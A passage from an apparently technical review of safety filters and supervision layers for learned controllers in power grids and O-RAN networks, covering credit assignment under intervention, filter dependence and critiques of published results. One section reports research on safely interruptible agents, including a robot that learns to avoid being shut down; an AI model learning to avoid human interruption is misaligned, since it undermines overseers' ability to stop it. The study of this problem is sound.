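A shield could come closer by offering more actions. With steps of 0.1 MW, each battery has 51 options and ten batteries have more than $10^{17}$ joint actions. The filter's programme for the same ten batteries has only ten unknowns. But much of the difficulty moves to finding the barrier functions. The line's barrier function is a simple subtraction, but computing one for a single pair of air taxis took Choi and colleagues up to an hour on a graphics processor. They did this before the flights, so it did not slow the filter, but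 they consider it intractable to repeat the calculation for every possible group of aircraft.

A small correction also does not guarantee good performance. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, masking and projection in single-agent tests. All three were safe, but replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, even though the replacement action may be unrelated to the one the controller proposed.

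A filter may also need a fallback for when the solver takes too long, or when the programme has no solution and the designer has allowed no slack. However, by the time the filter fails to find a solution, the system may already be in a state from which the fallback cannot recover.

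## What happens to learning when a supervisor keeps intervening?

When a supervision layer intervenes, the network carries out a different action from the one the learned controller proposed, and the reward results from the action carried out. The training algorithm has to credit that reward to either the proposed action or the executed one. Which action gets the credit affects what the controller learns to propose, and therefore what would happen if someone switched the layer off.

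### Which action gets the credit?

Suppose battery B always sends 3 MW down the 6 MW line, which leaves 3 MW for battery A. A's controller can propose 0, 3 or 5 MW, and the layer cuts a 5 MW proposal to 3 MW. Each step lasts an hour, and A earns €100 per megawatt-hour. The controller tracks the average reward for each action and proposes the action with the highest average.

| Update | Average for 0 MW | Average for 3 MW | Average for 5 MW | What A learns to propose |
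|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposed action | €0 | €300 | €300 | 3 or 5 MW |
| Credit the executed action | €0 | €300 | No data | Depends on the estimate for 5 MW |
| Credit the proposed action, minus €50 per intervention | €0 | €300 | €250 | 3 MW |

Under the first rule, with the layer in place, an agent gets the same reward for proposing 5 MW as for proposing 3 MW. Without the layer, proposing 5 MW would load the line to 8 MW.

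The second rule gives accurate values for the actions that the network carries out, but A never observes the result of 5 MW. If its estimate for 5 MW starts at zero and stays there, A settles on 3 MW. A neural network might extrapolate from 0 and 3 MW and estimate €500 for 5 MW. A would then propose 5 MW every hour, the layer would cut it each time, and the estimate would never change.

The penalty breaks the tie in favour of the safe proposal, but it can also make A too cautious. Suppose B is idle half the time and A cannot tell when. Proposing 5 MW earns €500 when B is idle and €300 when B is active and the layer cuts the proposal, or €400 on average. A penalty of €300 per intervention lowers that average to €250, so A proposes 3 MW and gives up an average of €100 an hour, even though the layer would have prevented every overload.

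If the layer is permanent, a designer can treat it as part of the network and assign the reward to the action the controller proposed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a safety filter need not lower the best performance a controller can reach within the safety limits, as long as the same filter stays on in operation. *FAITH* (2026) trains its controller this way. The reward has no safety term, and the controller adapts to interventions only because they change the reward it receives.

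### Policy gradients with a fallback

Policy-gradient methods adjust a controller's parameters $\theta$ directly, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. The standard formula assumes that the controller chose every action. Wigmore and colleagues adapt it for their queueing method, in which a fallback takes over at long backlogs. Let $I(s)$ be 1 in states where the fallback is in control and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the average backlog $\eta$ is then

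$$\nabla_\theta\,\eta(\pi_I)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-I(s))\,Q^{\pi_I}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

where $Q^{\pi_I}(s,a)$ measures the future backlog after action $a$ in state $s$, relative to the long-run average. The factor $1-I(s)$ appears because the fallback's choices do not depend on $\theta$, so changing $\theta$ cannot change what happens at those steps.

The learned controller's updates therefore don't directly include the fallback's actions. They still account for the consequences of causing an intervention, because $Q^{\pi_I}$ covers everything that follows, including the steps under the fallback. So the critic, which estimates future backlogs, trains on every step, while the controller trains only on the steps where it chose the action.

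Dropping the other steps is correct here because the switch depends only on the state. A safety filter's interventions also depend on the proposed action. If A's training skipped every step in which the filter cut a proposal from 5 MW to 3 MW, it would discard the evidence about proposals that are too high. With a filter, the update therefore has to keep those steps and attribute their outcomes to the proposed actions.

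### Learning to ignore interruptions

Sometimes a controller should not adapt to interventions at all. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and a human then shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wants the boxes brought in.

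Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy, not as part of the task:

$$\pi_{\text{exec}}(a\mid s)=p\,I(s)\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a\mid s)+\big(1-p\,I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 in states where the agent should be interrupted, $p$ is the probability that the interruption takes effect, and $\pi_{\text{int}}$ is the policy it imposes. An agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy $\pi$ eventually performs as well as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions.

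Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. It keeps a table of values and updates the entry for the executed action:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The update assumes that the agent will choose the best action next, even if an interruption is about to force a worse one. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually comes next, so interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

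The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, bounded rewards and suitably shrinking learning rates. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, so $p$ has to stay below 1 during training and approach 1 only in the limit. A layer that blocks every overload breaks this condition, because the agent never tries the blocked actions.

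Safe interruptibility also has a different aim from a layer that enforces a permanent limit. If A's reward counts only sales, a safely interruptible A would learn that 5 MW is worth €500 and keep proposing it. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward already describes the task correctly, so here it would have to penalize A for overloads. Ignoring interruptions makes more sense when their cause is temporary, such as maintenance on the line.

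### Interrupting one agent misleads the others

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is too close behind for it to be safe. Nobody ever interrupts Bob's car, but it learns from the interruptions to Adam's car to follow closely, accepting a small penalty for doing so. When Adam later needs to brake on snow, he can't do it safely.

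Because agents that learn together may never converge, El Mhamdi and colleagues drop the requirement that each learns an optimal policy. Their criterion, *dynamic safe interruptibility*, instead requires that agents keep exploring all states and actions, and that the next value update does not depend on how often interruptions take effect, given the current value tables, state and actions.

Q-learning satisfies this if each agent observes all the actions and keeps a value for every joint action. Interruptions change how often each joint action occurs, but not its consequences. However, each agent's table of values grows exponentially with the number of agents.

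Independent learners, which record only their own actions, fail even in a very simple game. Agents A and B each choose option 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match. B currently prefers option 1, interruptions also force B to choose 1, and B otherwise explores at random with probability $\varepsilon$. When A chooses 0, its chance of a reward is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-p)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, this is 10% without interruptions and 1% with $p=0.9$. A learns a lower value for option 0 because the supervisor keeps interrupting B, which is a form of non-stationarity.

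El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by telling every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and deleting those steps from the training data. They prove that independent Q-learners then meet their definition. The proof assumes that interruptions depend on the state, and they warn that deleting steps according to their outcome can bias learning.

A filter on the batteries' shared line would cause such a bias. Suppose it intervenes only when both batteries propose discharging 5 MW. After the deletions, A's remaining data about discharging 5 MW would come only from hours when B was idle, so A would learn that full discharge never conflicts with B.

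The exploration requirement is also severe. In one schedule that the theorem allows, after $n$ visits to a state, each of $m$ agents has a probability of $n^{-1/m}$ of exploring and the same probability of ignoring an interruption. With ten agents, both probabilities are still 25% after a million visits. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed the schedule for a worst case of attempted interruptions to every agent at every step, and they expect faster schedules to work in practice. Even so, a layer would be no use for protecting a line if agents ignored its interruptions a quarter of the time. The theorems also cover only finite value tables and fully observed states, whereas most controllers in current research are neural networks with partial observations.

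### Telling agents when the filter acts

Agents can also use information about interventions to coordinate. Galliera, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Network Bridging*, trained simulated drones to maintain a communication path between two moving targets. Each drone has a filter that keeps it in place if its safety zone at the next position would overlap a neighbour's. This prevents collisions but can leave drones blocking each other, so the researchers let them learn to avoid or escape these deadlocks.

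Each drone's observations included a signal for every neighbour, showing whether the filter had blocked a move because of that pair of drones. The researchers tested each version in 100 new episodes of 100 steps, always with the filter on.

| Training | Share of time with a path between the targets | Interventions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No filter and no signal | 37.6% | 27.0 |
| Filter and signal | 50.1% | 20.5 |
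| Filter, signal and a penalty of 10 per blocked move | 45.0% | 15.3 |
| As above, and the episode ends at the first blocked move | 10.9% | 9.8 |

Penalties reduced interventions but also coverage, as in the battery example. Galliera and colleagues suggest that agents may exploit the filter to perform better. Ending episodes early hurt performance the most, perhaps because it gave the drones little practice at recovering from a blocked move.

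The first two rows differ in both the filter and the signal, so comparing them does not separate the two effects. In a further test, drones told only that their own filter had acted in the previous step earned less reward and triggered more interventions than drones given a signal for each neighbour. Results varied widely between episodes, and the best version's coverage had a standard deviation of 12.7 percentage points.

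### Learning from rejected and corrected actions

A training algorithm can also use both the proposed and the executed action. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) trains a single controller to set capacitors and batteries on a simulated 13-node distribution feeder. The "human" in the title is a set of rules that imitates an operator.

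At each step, the rules simulate the proposed action's effect on voltages. If any voltage would leave the band of 5% either side of nominal, the rules try switching a capacitor, then adjust the batteries' reactive power, and then their active power. The training data keep both versions of the step. The corrected action gets its own reward, and the rejected action gets a reward that is lower by at least a fixed margin:

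$$r_{\text{rejected}}\le r_{\text{corrected}}-\Delta_r$$

The simulation supplies the consequences of the rejected action, so nobody has to try it on the feeder. Those consequences would be missing from the data if training credited only the executed action. Training also pulls the controller's choice directly towards the corrected action, and an adaptive penalty discourages voltage violations.

Akter and Nazaripouya then tested the controller without the corrections, over 50 simulated days of 24 intervals each. It had no voltage violations, while the four comparison methods had between 0.36% and 2.82% of voltage readings outside the band. The best of the four had also trained with rule-based corrections, but only to reactive power and without the adaptive penalty. Corrections during training are therefore not enough by themselves to remove every violation.

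The new controller also had the lowest power losses in this test. It had no violations in 1,200 intervals, but if the intervals are independent, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.25% of intervals, at 95% confidence. With hourly intervals, that would be up to about 22 hours of violations a year.

### Does the controller still work without the layer?

Robot experiments show both outcomes. *CBF-RL* (2025) tested controllers in more than 1,000 random environments. Those trained with a filter alone performed well with it on but much worse with it off. Those that also had a safety term in their reward could still reach their goal with the filter off. This fits the battery example, in which the layer by itself gave A no reason to prefer 3 MW to 5 MW.

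Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test, in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 single agents with different layers, penalties and ways of recording corrections, using ten random seeds for each combination, and tested each agent with its layer on and off. They conclude that training with a layer always carries a risk of dependence. Simplex layers with a predefined safe set helped learning most. Hamilton and colleagues also tried to reproduce earlier safe-learning studies and found that almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once the comparisons were fair, a reason to be cautious about small differences between methods.

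A safety term in the reward does not always make the supervision layer unnecessary. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers that also choose how long to wait before acting again, and finds that a reward based on a Lyapunov function could not replace the layer. The controllers needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode with the layer than without it.

Some designers accept that a controller will depend on the filter it trained with. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps each controller paired with that filter in live use and describes the pairing as critical to the method. The controller learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides by that filter. On a network, replacing the filter could therefore hurt performance, for example when an operator tightens a line's limit after training.

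None of these tests removed a layer from several learned controllers that share a network. To judge how much the controllers rely on the layer, an operator could start by counting interventions, since the layer already compares each proposal with the limits. The best-performing drones in the study by Galliera and colleagues still triggered about 20 per episode, so they relied on the filter. A low count would be weaker evidence that controllers can manage alone, because the layer was helping to keep the network in safe states during the count. Without the layer, one uncorrected mistake could take the network into states that none of the controllers encountered in training.

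## What has been shown in power grids?

An agent on a power grid can open and close lines, change the output of generators, set the reactive power of inverters, or charge and discharge batteries. When it opens a line, the power on that line moves to other lines at once, but an overloaded line usually takes minutes to overheat. A mismatch between generation and demand shifts the frequency within seconds. Voltage responds almost immediately to an inverter's reactive power, so badly tuned inverters can push the voltage out of range before a central computer collects its measurements. A battery changes line loadings and voltages just as quickly, though it takes hours to drain.

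### One agent and a shield on a transmission grid

Transmission grids carry power over long distances at high voltage. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* tests a shield for them in Grid2Op, a simulator that calculates power flows, applies line limits and models cascading failures. A single learned controller acts on the whole grid. At each step it either does nothing or disconnects one line, which can redirect power away from an overloaded area.

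The shield simulates the proposed action one step ahead and calculates each line's loading, which is its power flow divided by its limit. It rejects the action if any loading would exceed 0.98. The main text describes a search for the closest safe alternative, but according to the appendix, the shield replaces a rejected action with doing nothing.

The controller trained on Case14, a small Grid2Op grid. The stress test then forced a line out of service in each of 20 episodes of up to 200 steps. In the "hierarchical" controller in the last row, a high-level policy proposes goals for the grid's topology and a lower level carries them out.

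| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Interventions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned, with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the ordinary controller's survival time, but the average peak loading was still 14% above the limit. This contradicts the paper's claim that the shield enforces hard limits however poor the policy is. The loading probably stayed above the limit because the outage itself overloads other lines, and the controller has few options besides doing nothing, which leaves them overloaded.

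With the hierarchical controller, the shield intervened only once every four episodes on average, so the controller's performance probably came mostly from its policy. The stress test did not include this controller without the shield, which would have shown whether this was true. Under normal conditions, the shield made less difference to the ordinary controller, raising its survival from 164.3 to 187.6 steps.

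The paper also claims that the method transfers to unseen grids without retraining. On a larger grid, the hierarchical controller with a shield survived all 200 steps, but so did the ordinary controller without a shield. Their peak loadings were also close (0.87 and 0.88), so this test gives little evidence that the architecture made the transfer possible. The shield did help the hierarchical controller, whose peak loading was 0.98 without it.

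Some details of the paper are unreliable. It gives the larger grid 118 buses in one place and 59 lines in another, although connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. The manuscript still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures. Its results need to be reproduced independently. The paper leaves multi-agent control to future work.

In a voltage emergency, a transmission operator can also disconnect customers. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) note that the standard scheme often disconnects far more demand than necessary. They tested two safer learning methods, one based on barrier functions, on a simulated 39-bus grid.

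### Predicting voltages without a grid model

Distribution grids carry power from the transmission grid to customers, and their voltages depend on what all the connected devices do. A safety filter normally needs the grid's layout and line data, which the grid operator has but the owners of batteries and solar panels usually do not.

Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou (2025), in *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources*, replace the grid model with a linear formula fitted to data. Their filter makes the smallest correction to the proposed joint action that satisfies

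$$V_{\min}\le f_n(o,a')\le V_{\max}\qquad\text{at every bus } n$$

where $a'$ is the corrected joint action, $o$ contains the agents' observations, and $f_n$ predicts the voltage at bus $n$.

The researchers added the filter to MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that trains local controllers with central critics. Five agents each managed one building on a simulated 33-bus network. Each agent could charge or discharge a 25-kilowatt-hour battery at up to 5 kilowatts and cut its building's net demand by up to half. It earned money by providing this flexibility to the electricity market.

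| Method | Voltage violations in one test week | Shortfall in net benefit from the best schedule in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG with the filter | 0 | 12% |
| MADDPG with a penalty | 1 | 15% |
| MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, with a penalty | 3 | 16% |

The filter did not reduce earnings in this test, but the agents without it had little financial incentive to avoid voltage violations. Exceeding a voltage limit by 1% of the nominal voltage cost them only a cent or two, while exceeding the limit on total demand reduction cost €10 per kilowatt-hour. The batteries were also small compared with each building's 150 kilowatts of solar panels, so they could do little to change the voltages.

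The filter constrains only the predicted voltages, although Mylonas and colleagues attribute the absence of violations to the design. The predictions had an average error of 0.00138 *per unit*, a scale on which 1 is the nominal voltage. If the upper limit were 1.05 and the filter allowed a predicted voltage of exactly 1.05, an average error could put the real voltage at 1.0514. A designer could tighten the limits to allow for errors, but to guarantee no violations, the margin would have to cover the largest possible error, not just the average. During training, the algorithm also adds random exploration after the filter, so the agents carry out actions that the filter has not checked.

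The experiment still needed a grid model, because the researchers used power-flow calculations to produce the data for fitting the formula. Owners without a model would need voltage measurements from all 33 buses, including the 28 without an agent, and would have to refit the formula when the operator reconfigured the grid. The filter also has to collect proposals from all five agents.

Voltage filters of this kind go back at least to *SAVER* (2021), which described one that could be added to most standard learning algorithms and could handle several buses at their voltage limits at once.

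### When the fallback is learned too

A *soft open point* is a power-electronic device that connects two feeders (the lines that supply an area) where operators would otherwise keep a switch open. It can move power between the feeders and adjust reactive power. In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026) trained three agents, one for each soft open point, on a simulated 123-bus feeder. The agents had to balance the load across the three phases of the supply and keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.03 per unit.

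Each device's active power $P$ and reactive power $Q$ must satisfy $P^2+Q^2\le S^2$, where $S$ is the device's rating. A calculation built into the controller keeps its commands within this limit. For example, if the controller uses 60% of the rating for reactive power, 80% remains for active power, because $0.6^2+0.8^2=1$. The calculation also balances the power entering and leaving the device, allowing for losses. It does not protect the grid's voltages, which depend on all three devices together.

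A central neural network, the classifier, scores each joint action by predicting only whether any voltage would leave the permitted range. If the score is positive, the agents carry out their proposed actions. Otherwise, all three agents switch to a second set of learned policies, called recourse policies. The arrangement resembles Simplex, but here the decision module and the fallback are both learned, and neither has been proven safe.

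The simulator labels every executed action with $y=1$ if the voltages stayed within their limits and $y=-1$ if they did not. Training the classifier reduces the average of

$$\ell=\max(0,\,1-yC)$$

where $C$ is the score. An unsafe action with a score of zero or more has a loss of at least 1. If all violations come from such actions, the probability of a violation in any step cannot exceed the average loss. An average loss of 0.02 would therefore allow violations in up to 2% of steps, or about ten of the 480 three-minute steps in a day.

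The proof assumes that every recourse action scores at least zero, but the system carries out recourse actions whatever their score. If a recourse action is unsafe and the classifier correctly scores it at −1, the voltages leave their limits but the loss is zero, so the bound does not account for the violation. The bound also depends on the average loss in live use, which an operator can only estimate from past data.

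Hussain and colleagues add a second bound, on violations that the classifier had scored as clearly safe. They state it as the probability of such a score given a violation, but their argument bounds only the probability that both happen in the same step.

The agents did well in the simulation. Over eight test days, or 3,840 steps, violations occurred in about two steps (0.05%). The largest reported voltage deviation was 0.004 per unit. Their average reward was 0.957 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.929 to 0.935 for four other learning methods and 0.989 for an optimiser with a full grid model. The optimiser needed 11 to 25 minutes to plan a day and often failed to find a solution.

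The researchers also compared methods on a safety score that multiplies the total size of the violations by their frequency, so lower is better. The new method scored 0.006, the best rival 0.076 and the worst 35.01. Multiplying exaggerates the differences, since a method with a third as many violations, each a third as large, can score up to 27 times lower.

After training, the agents can run with or without the classifier and recourse policies. A decision takes 11 milliseconds with them and 6 without. Decisions are three minutes apart, so the extra 5 milliseconds are no reason to leave the supervision layer out. Removing it would not make the controllers fully local either, because each one uses power data from across the grid. It is unclear from the paper which version produced the test results, so the two violations may have occurred with the learned controllers running alone.

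### Building stability into the controllers

A designer can also restrict what the controllers can learn so that they do not destabilise the voltages. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, give each inverter a controller that observes only the voltage at its own bus. The controller must respond monotonically, so the higher the voltage, the more it reduces its reactive power, or the less it raises it. A limit on the slope of this response prevents the controller from overreacting.

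Suppose a voltage is $e$ above its target, and each step the inverter lowers it by $c\,e$. The deviation after one step is

$$e_{t+1}=(1-c)\,e_t$$

With $c=0.5$, the deviation halves at every step. With $c=1.5$, the voltage overshoots, but each overshoot is half as large as the last. With $c=2.5$, a deviation of 0.04 becomes −0.06, then 0.09, and keeps growing. The voltage settles only if $c$ is between 0 and 2.

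If two inverters, each with $c=1.5$, are at almost the same point on the grid, both respond to the same deviation $e$. Together they correct it by $3e$, so the deviation doubles in size at every step. As with the batteries' shared line, the problem occurs only when both controllers act.

The safe slope therefore depends on the grid's matrix $X$, which describes how each inverter's reactive power affects every voltage. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) compares a uniform slope limit of $2/\lambda_{\max}(X)$, where $\lambda_{\max}(X)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $X$, with separate limits for each bus. In the example, the uniform limit would restrict $c$ to about 1 for each inverter. With separate limits, the average cost was about 5% lower than with the uniform limit and 18% lower than with the best linear controller.

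Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, prove stability for a larger class of controllers. They approximate the grid as linear, $v=Xq+\hat v$, where $v$ contains the voltages, $q$ the inverters' reactive power, and $\hat v$ the effect of everything else. At each step, the inverters move a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards the outputs $\phi(v)$ that their controllers request:

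$$q(t+1)=q(t)+\varepsilon\,\big(\phi(v(t))-q(t)\big)$$

The Lyapunov function is $D=(v-v^*)^\top X^{-1}(v-v^*)$, which measures how far the voltages are from the point $v^*$ where they settle. Substituting the update into $D$ gives three terms. Monotonicity makes one of them zero or negative, and what remains is

$$D(t+1)\ \le\ \big[(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2L^2\|X\|^2\big]\,D(t)$$

where $L$ limits the slope of $\phi$ and $\|X\|$ measures how strongly reactive power affects voltage. The bracket is below 1 if $\varepsilon$ is below both 1 and $2/(1+L^2\|X\|^2)$. If $L\|X\|=3$, for example, $\varepsilon$ has to be below 0.2. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the bracket is 0.9, so $D$ falls by at least 10% per step.

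The controllers' neural networks can represent only monotone responses, so Feng and colleagues can guarantee stability both during and after training. Zhang, Dong and Pan (2020), in *Lyapunov-Based Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Multi-agent Control*, instead add a Lyapunov condition to the training objective. Their theorem requires the condition to hold in every state, which they acknowledge is impossible to check when there are infinitely many states. They tested the method on agents that had to meet at a target, not on a grid.

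In simulations by Feng and colleagues, the monotone controllers always stabilised the voltages, while standard reinforcement learning often did not. They also reduced control costs by 26.7% and recovery time by 23.6% on average compared with a widely used linear controller. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) also uses monotone neural networks, here to control frequency by setting the power injected at each bus.

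Monotonicity can be stricter than necessary when inverters exchange measurements. Yuan and colleagues require only that the controllers are monotone as a group:

$$\sum_i\big(\phi_i(v)-\phi_i(v')\big)(v_i-v_i')\le 0\qquad\text{for all voltages } v, v'$$

One inverter may then respond in the "wrong" direction if others compensate. To enforce this condition, the researchers give each group of communicating inverters a shared convex function, represented by a neural network, and derive the controllers from its slopes. They tested the method on a 49-bus model of a university campus with 13 solar installations. The controllers learned by imitating optimal solutions, not by reinforcement learning.

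### What a supervision layer would still have to catch

Restricting controllers to stable ones should reduce the number of interventions caused by inverters working against each other. None of these voltage studies tested this by counting interventions with and without the restriction.

A voltage can be stable but outside its limits. Suppose strong sunshine raises a voltage to 1.08 per unit, and the inverters can lower it by at most 0.02. The voltage settles at 1.06, above a limit of 1.05, even though every controller behaves as the theorem requires. Yuan and colleagues leave voltage limits out of their training problem because the inverters' capacity may be too small to meet them. A supervision layer would then need another way to lower the voltage, such as reducing solar output.

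The capacity limits also weaken the proof for communicating inverters. An inverter at its maximum can no longer compensate for another's response, so the group may stop being monotone. Yuan and colleagues note that their theory does not cover the step that caps each output.

Rewiring can also cause instability. If an operator closes one switch and opens another, reactive power may affect an inverter's voltage twice as strongly as before. A controller with $c=1.5$ then has $c=3$ and becomes unstable, even though its neural network has not changed. On the real, nonlinear grid, the proof covers only voltages that start close enough to the settling point, and Yuan and colleagues do not establish how close. They also assume that demand and solar output change much more slowly than the inverters respond. With measurement errors or communication delays, the voltages stay near the settling point,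 but the possible deviation grows with the error.

### How large were the tests?

All the experiments were simulations, although several used recorded demand and solar data.

| Study | Grid | Agents | Supervision layer in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* | Case14, plus a larger grid of disputed size | 1 | Shield |
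| Mylonas and colleagues | 33 buses | 5 | Safety filter |
| Hussain and colleagues | 123 buses | 3 | Learned classifier and fallback, optional |
| Yuan and colleagues | 49 buses | 13, trained by imitation | None |

*StableRL VoltageCtrl*, by Shi, Qu and colleagues, provides the code for an earlier version of the monotone controllers. That version ran on a 56-bus system. The microgrid under Distributed Simplex had six buses, and the voltage controller that learned from rule-based corrections ran on 13 nodes.

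The layers also had unusually accurate information. The Grid2Op shield predicted the result of each action using the same simulator that then carried out the action. Mylonas and colleagues fitted their voltage formula to calculated power flows, and Hussain and colleagues trained their classifier on labels from a simulator. None of these tests shows how well a layer works when the operator's record of the grid is wrong.

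Both distribution-grid studies with a supervision layer tested it under ordinary variations in demand and sunshine. Only the Grid2Op study tested a run-time layer under forced line outages, and it used a single agent.

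## What has been shown in telecom networks?

A radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations. Traditionally, one supplier provides both a base station and its control software. In an *open radio access network* (O-RAN), an operator can install control applications from several suppliers on a shared platform. The fast ones, called xApps, act on timescales of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. One might save energy while another extends coverage, and both can change the same cells. The agents in the grid studies trained together in one simulator, but separately built xApps may run together for the first time on a live network, so something outside them has to manage their combined effect.

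### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

*xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) describes three kinds of conflict. In a *direct conflict*, two applications request incompatible values for the same parameter. For example, one lowers a cell's transmit power to save energy while the other raises it to improve coverage.

In an *indirect conflict*, the applications change different parameters that affect the same performance measure. One might lower the transmit power while another tilts the antenna downwards. Either change alone may be harmless, but together they could leave phones at the edge of the cell without a signal.

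In an *implicit conflict*, applications optimize different metrics by adjusting different parameters but still interfere with each other. For example, one application might reserve capacity for video calls, which slows other phones' connections. A second application that moves phones with slow connections to neighbouring cells could then start moving them back and forth.

*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) distinguishes indirect from implicit conflicts by whether the parameter has an explicit link to the affected measure. An implicit conflict can therefore become indirect once an engineer records the link.

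Direct conflicts are the easiest to detect, because two commands change the same parameter in the same cell. To detect an indirect conflict, the platform needs a table of which parameters affect which performance measures, to compare a new command with related settings it has already allowed. An implicit conflict may become visible only when performance drops, and several applications could be responsible.

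The platform can reject one of the commands, often according to a fixed priority (suppression), or restore earlier network settings after performance has dropped (rollback). Belter and Głąbowski find that existing O-RAN methods mostly rely on rules of these two types. Suppression can prevent the harm but may discard a useful command. Rollback acts only after users have experienced the harm, and the earlier settings may no longer suit the traffic.

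A conflict is also different from a violation. If two applications both cut a cell's power, a detector that checks only for conflicts will not react, even if phones lose their signal. Conversely, if one application requests a power increase of 1 decibel (dB) and another requests a decrease of 1 dB, the requests conflict, but carrying out both leaves the power unchanged.

### Stopping two applications from undoing each other

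Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues tested suppression on real radio equipment in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025). They used one base station, three phones and two xApps that divide the radio capacity between a priority group of phones and an ordinary group. The first xApp gives the priority group a larger share when that group has more phones. The second always divides the capacity equally.

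With one phone in each group, both xApps split the capacity equally. When a third phone joins the priority group, the first xApp's formula gives that group 7/12 of the capacity, or about 58%, while the second still gives it 50%. Each xApp recalculates every ten seconds, so without supervision they keep overwriting each other's settings.

The supervision layer always rejected the second xApp's command when it conflicted with the first's. Over ten runs with the layer and ten without, it reduced the average standard deviation of download speed by 78%, from 2.964 to 0.649 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Average speed changed little, from 14.2 to 15.1 Mbit/s.

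The experiment shows that suppression can stop an oscillation on real equipment. However, always rejecting the same xApp has much the same effect as switching it off during conflicts. The test covered a single direct conflict, and both xApps followed hand-written formulas.

### Deciding whether a conflict needs an intervention

In *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) consider whether the layer should act on every conflict. They simulated 13 base stations and 117 devices, with a coverage application that requests more transmit power and an energy application that requests less. The layer tries to keep the weakest signal in a cell at a received power of −95 dBm or higher (less negative values mean a stronger signal).

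For each conflict, the layer predicts the signal half a second ahead by adding the requested power changes to the current value. It also allows for an error of 3.36 dB in either direction, a margin that covered about 95% of the prediction errors in separate runs. If the requests are +1 and −1 dB, they cancel out, and the decision depends on the current signal:

- At −90 dBm, even the pessimistic prediction is above the limit, so the layer tolerates the conflict and sends both commands.
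- At −95 dBm, the outcome is uncertain, so the layer defers the power cut and sends only the increase.
- At −102 dBm, even the optimistic prediction is below the limit, so the layer mitigates the conflict by blocking the cut.

After two deferrals in a row, the layer has to mitigate by allowing as much of the power cut as is acceptable under the pessimistic prediction. At −92.5 dBm, for example, it allows 14% of the requested 1 dB cut.

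| Policy | Decisions with the signal below the limit | Throughput | Energy used by the radio units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 92.8% | 68.4 Mbit/s | 4,513 J |
| Coverage application always has priority | 78.5% | 76.8 Mbit/s | 4,426 J |
| Tolerate, defer or mitigate | 58.2% | 80.2 Mbit/s | 4,396 J |

The new method did best on every measure over 20 simulated runs, but the signal was still below the minimum at more than half of the decisions. The supervision layer can block a power reduction but does not request extra power. In 30 cases, blocking every reduction was not enough to meet the minimum.

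The improvement over fixed priority is also hard to explain from the rules alone. Fixed priority blocks the whole power cut in every conflict, so the new method never produces a larger net power increase than fixed priority for the same pair of requests. Less interference between cells could explain the higher throughput but not the higher received signal strength, which does not include interference. The cause may be how the policies changed later requests or which cell served each phone.

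Wadud and colleagues report 30% fewer interventions than with fixed priority. This figure comes from one run with 400 conflicts, in which the layer mitigated 280, deferred 101 and tolerated 19. A deferral also changes what the energy application would have done, so it is an intervention as defined here. Counting deferrals, interventions fell from 400 to 381, or by 4.75%.

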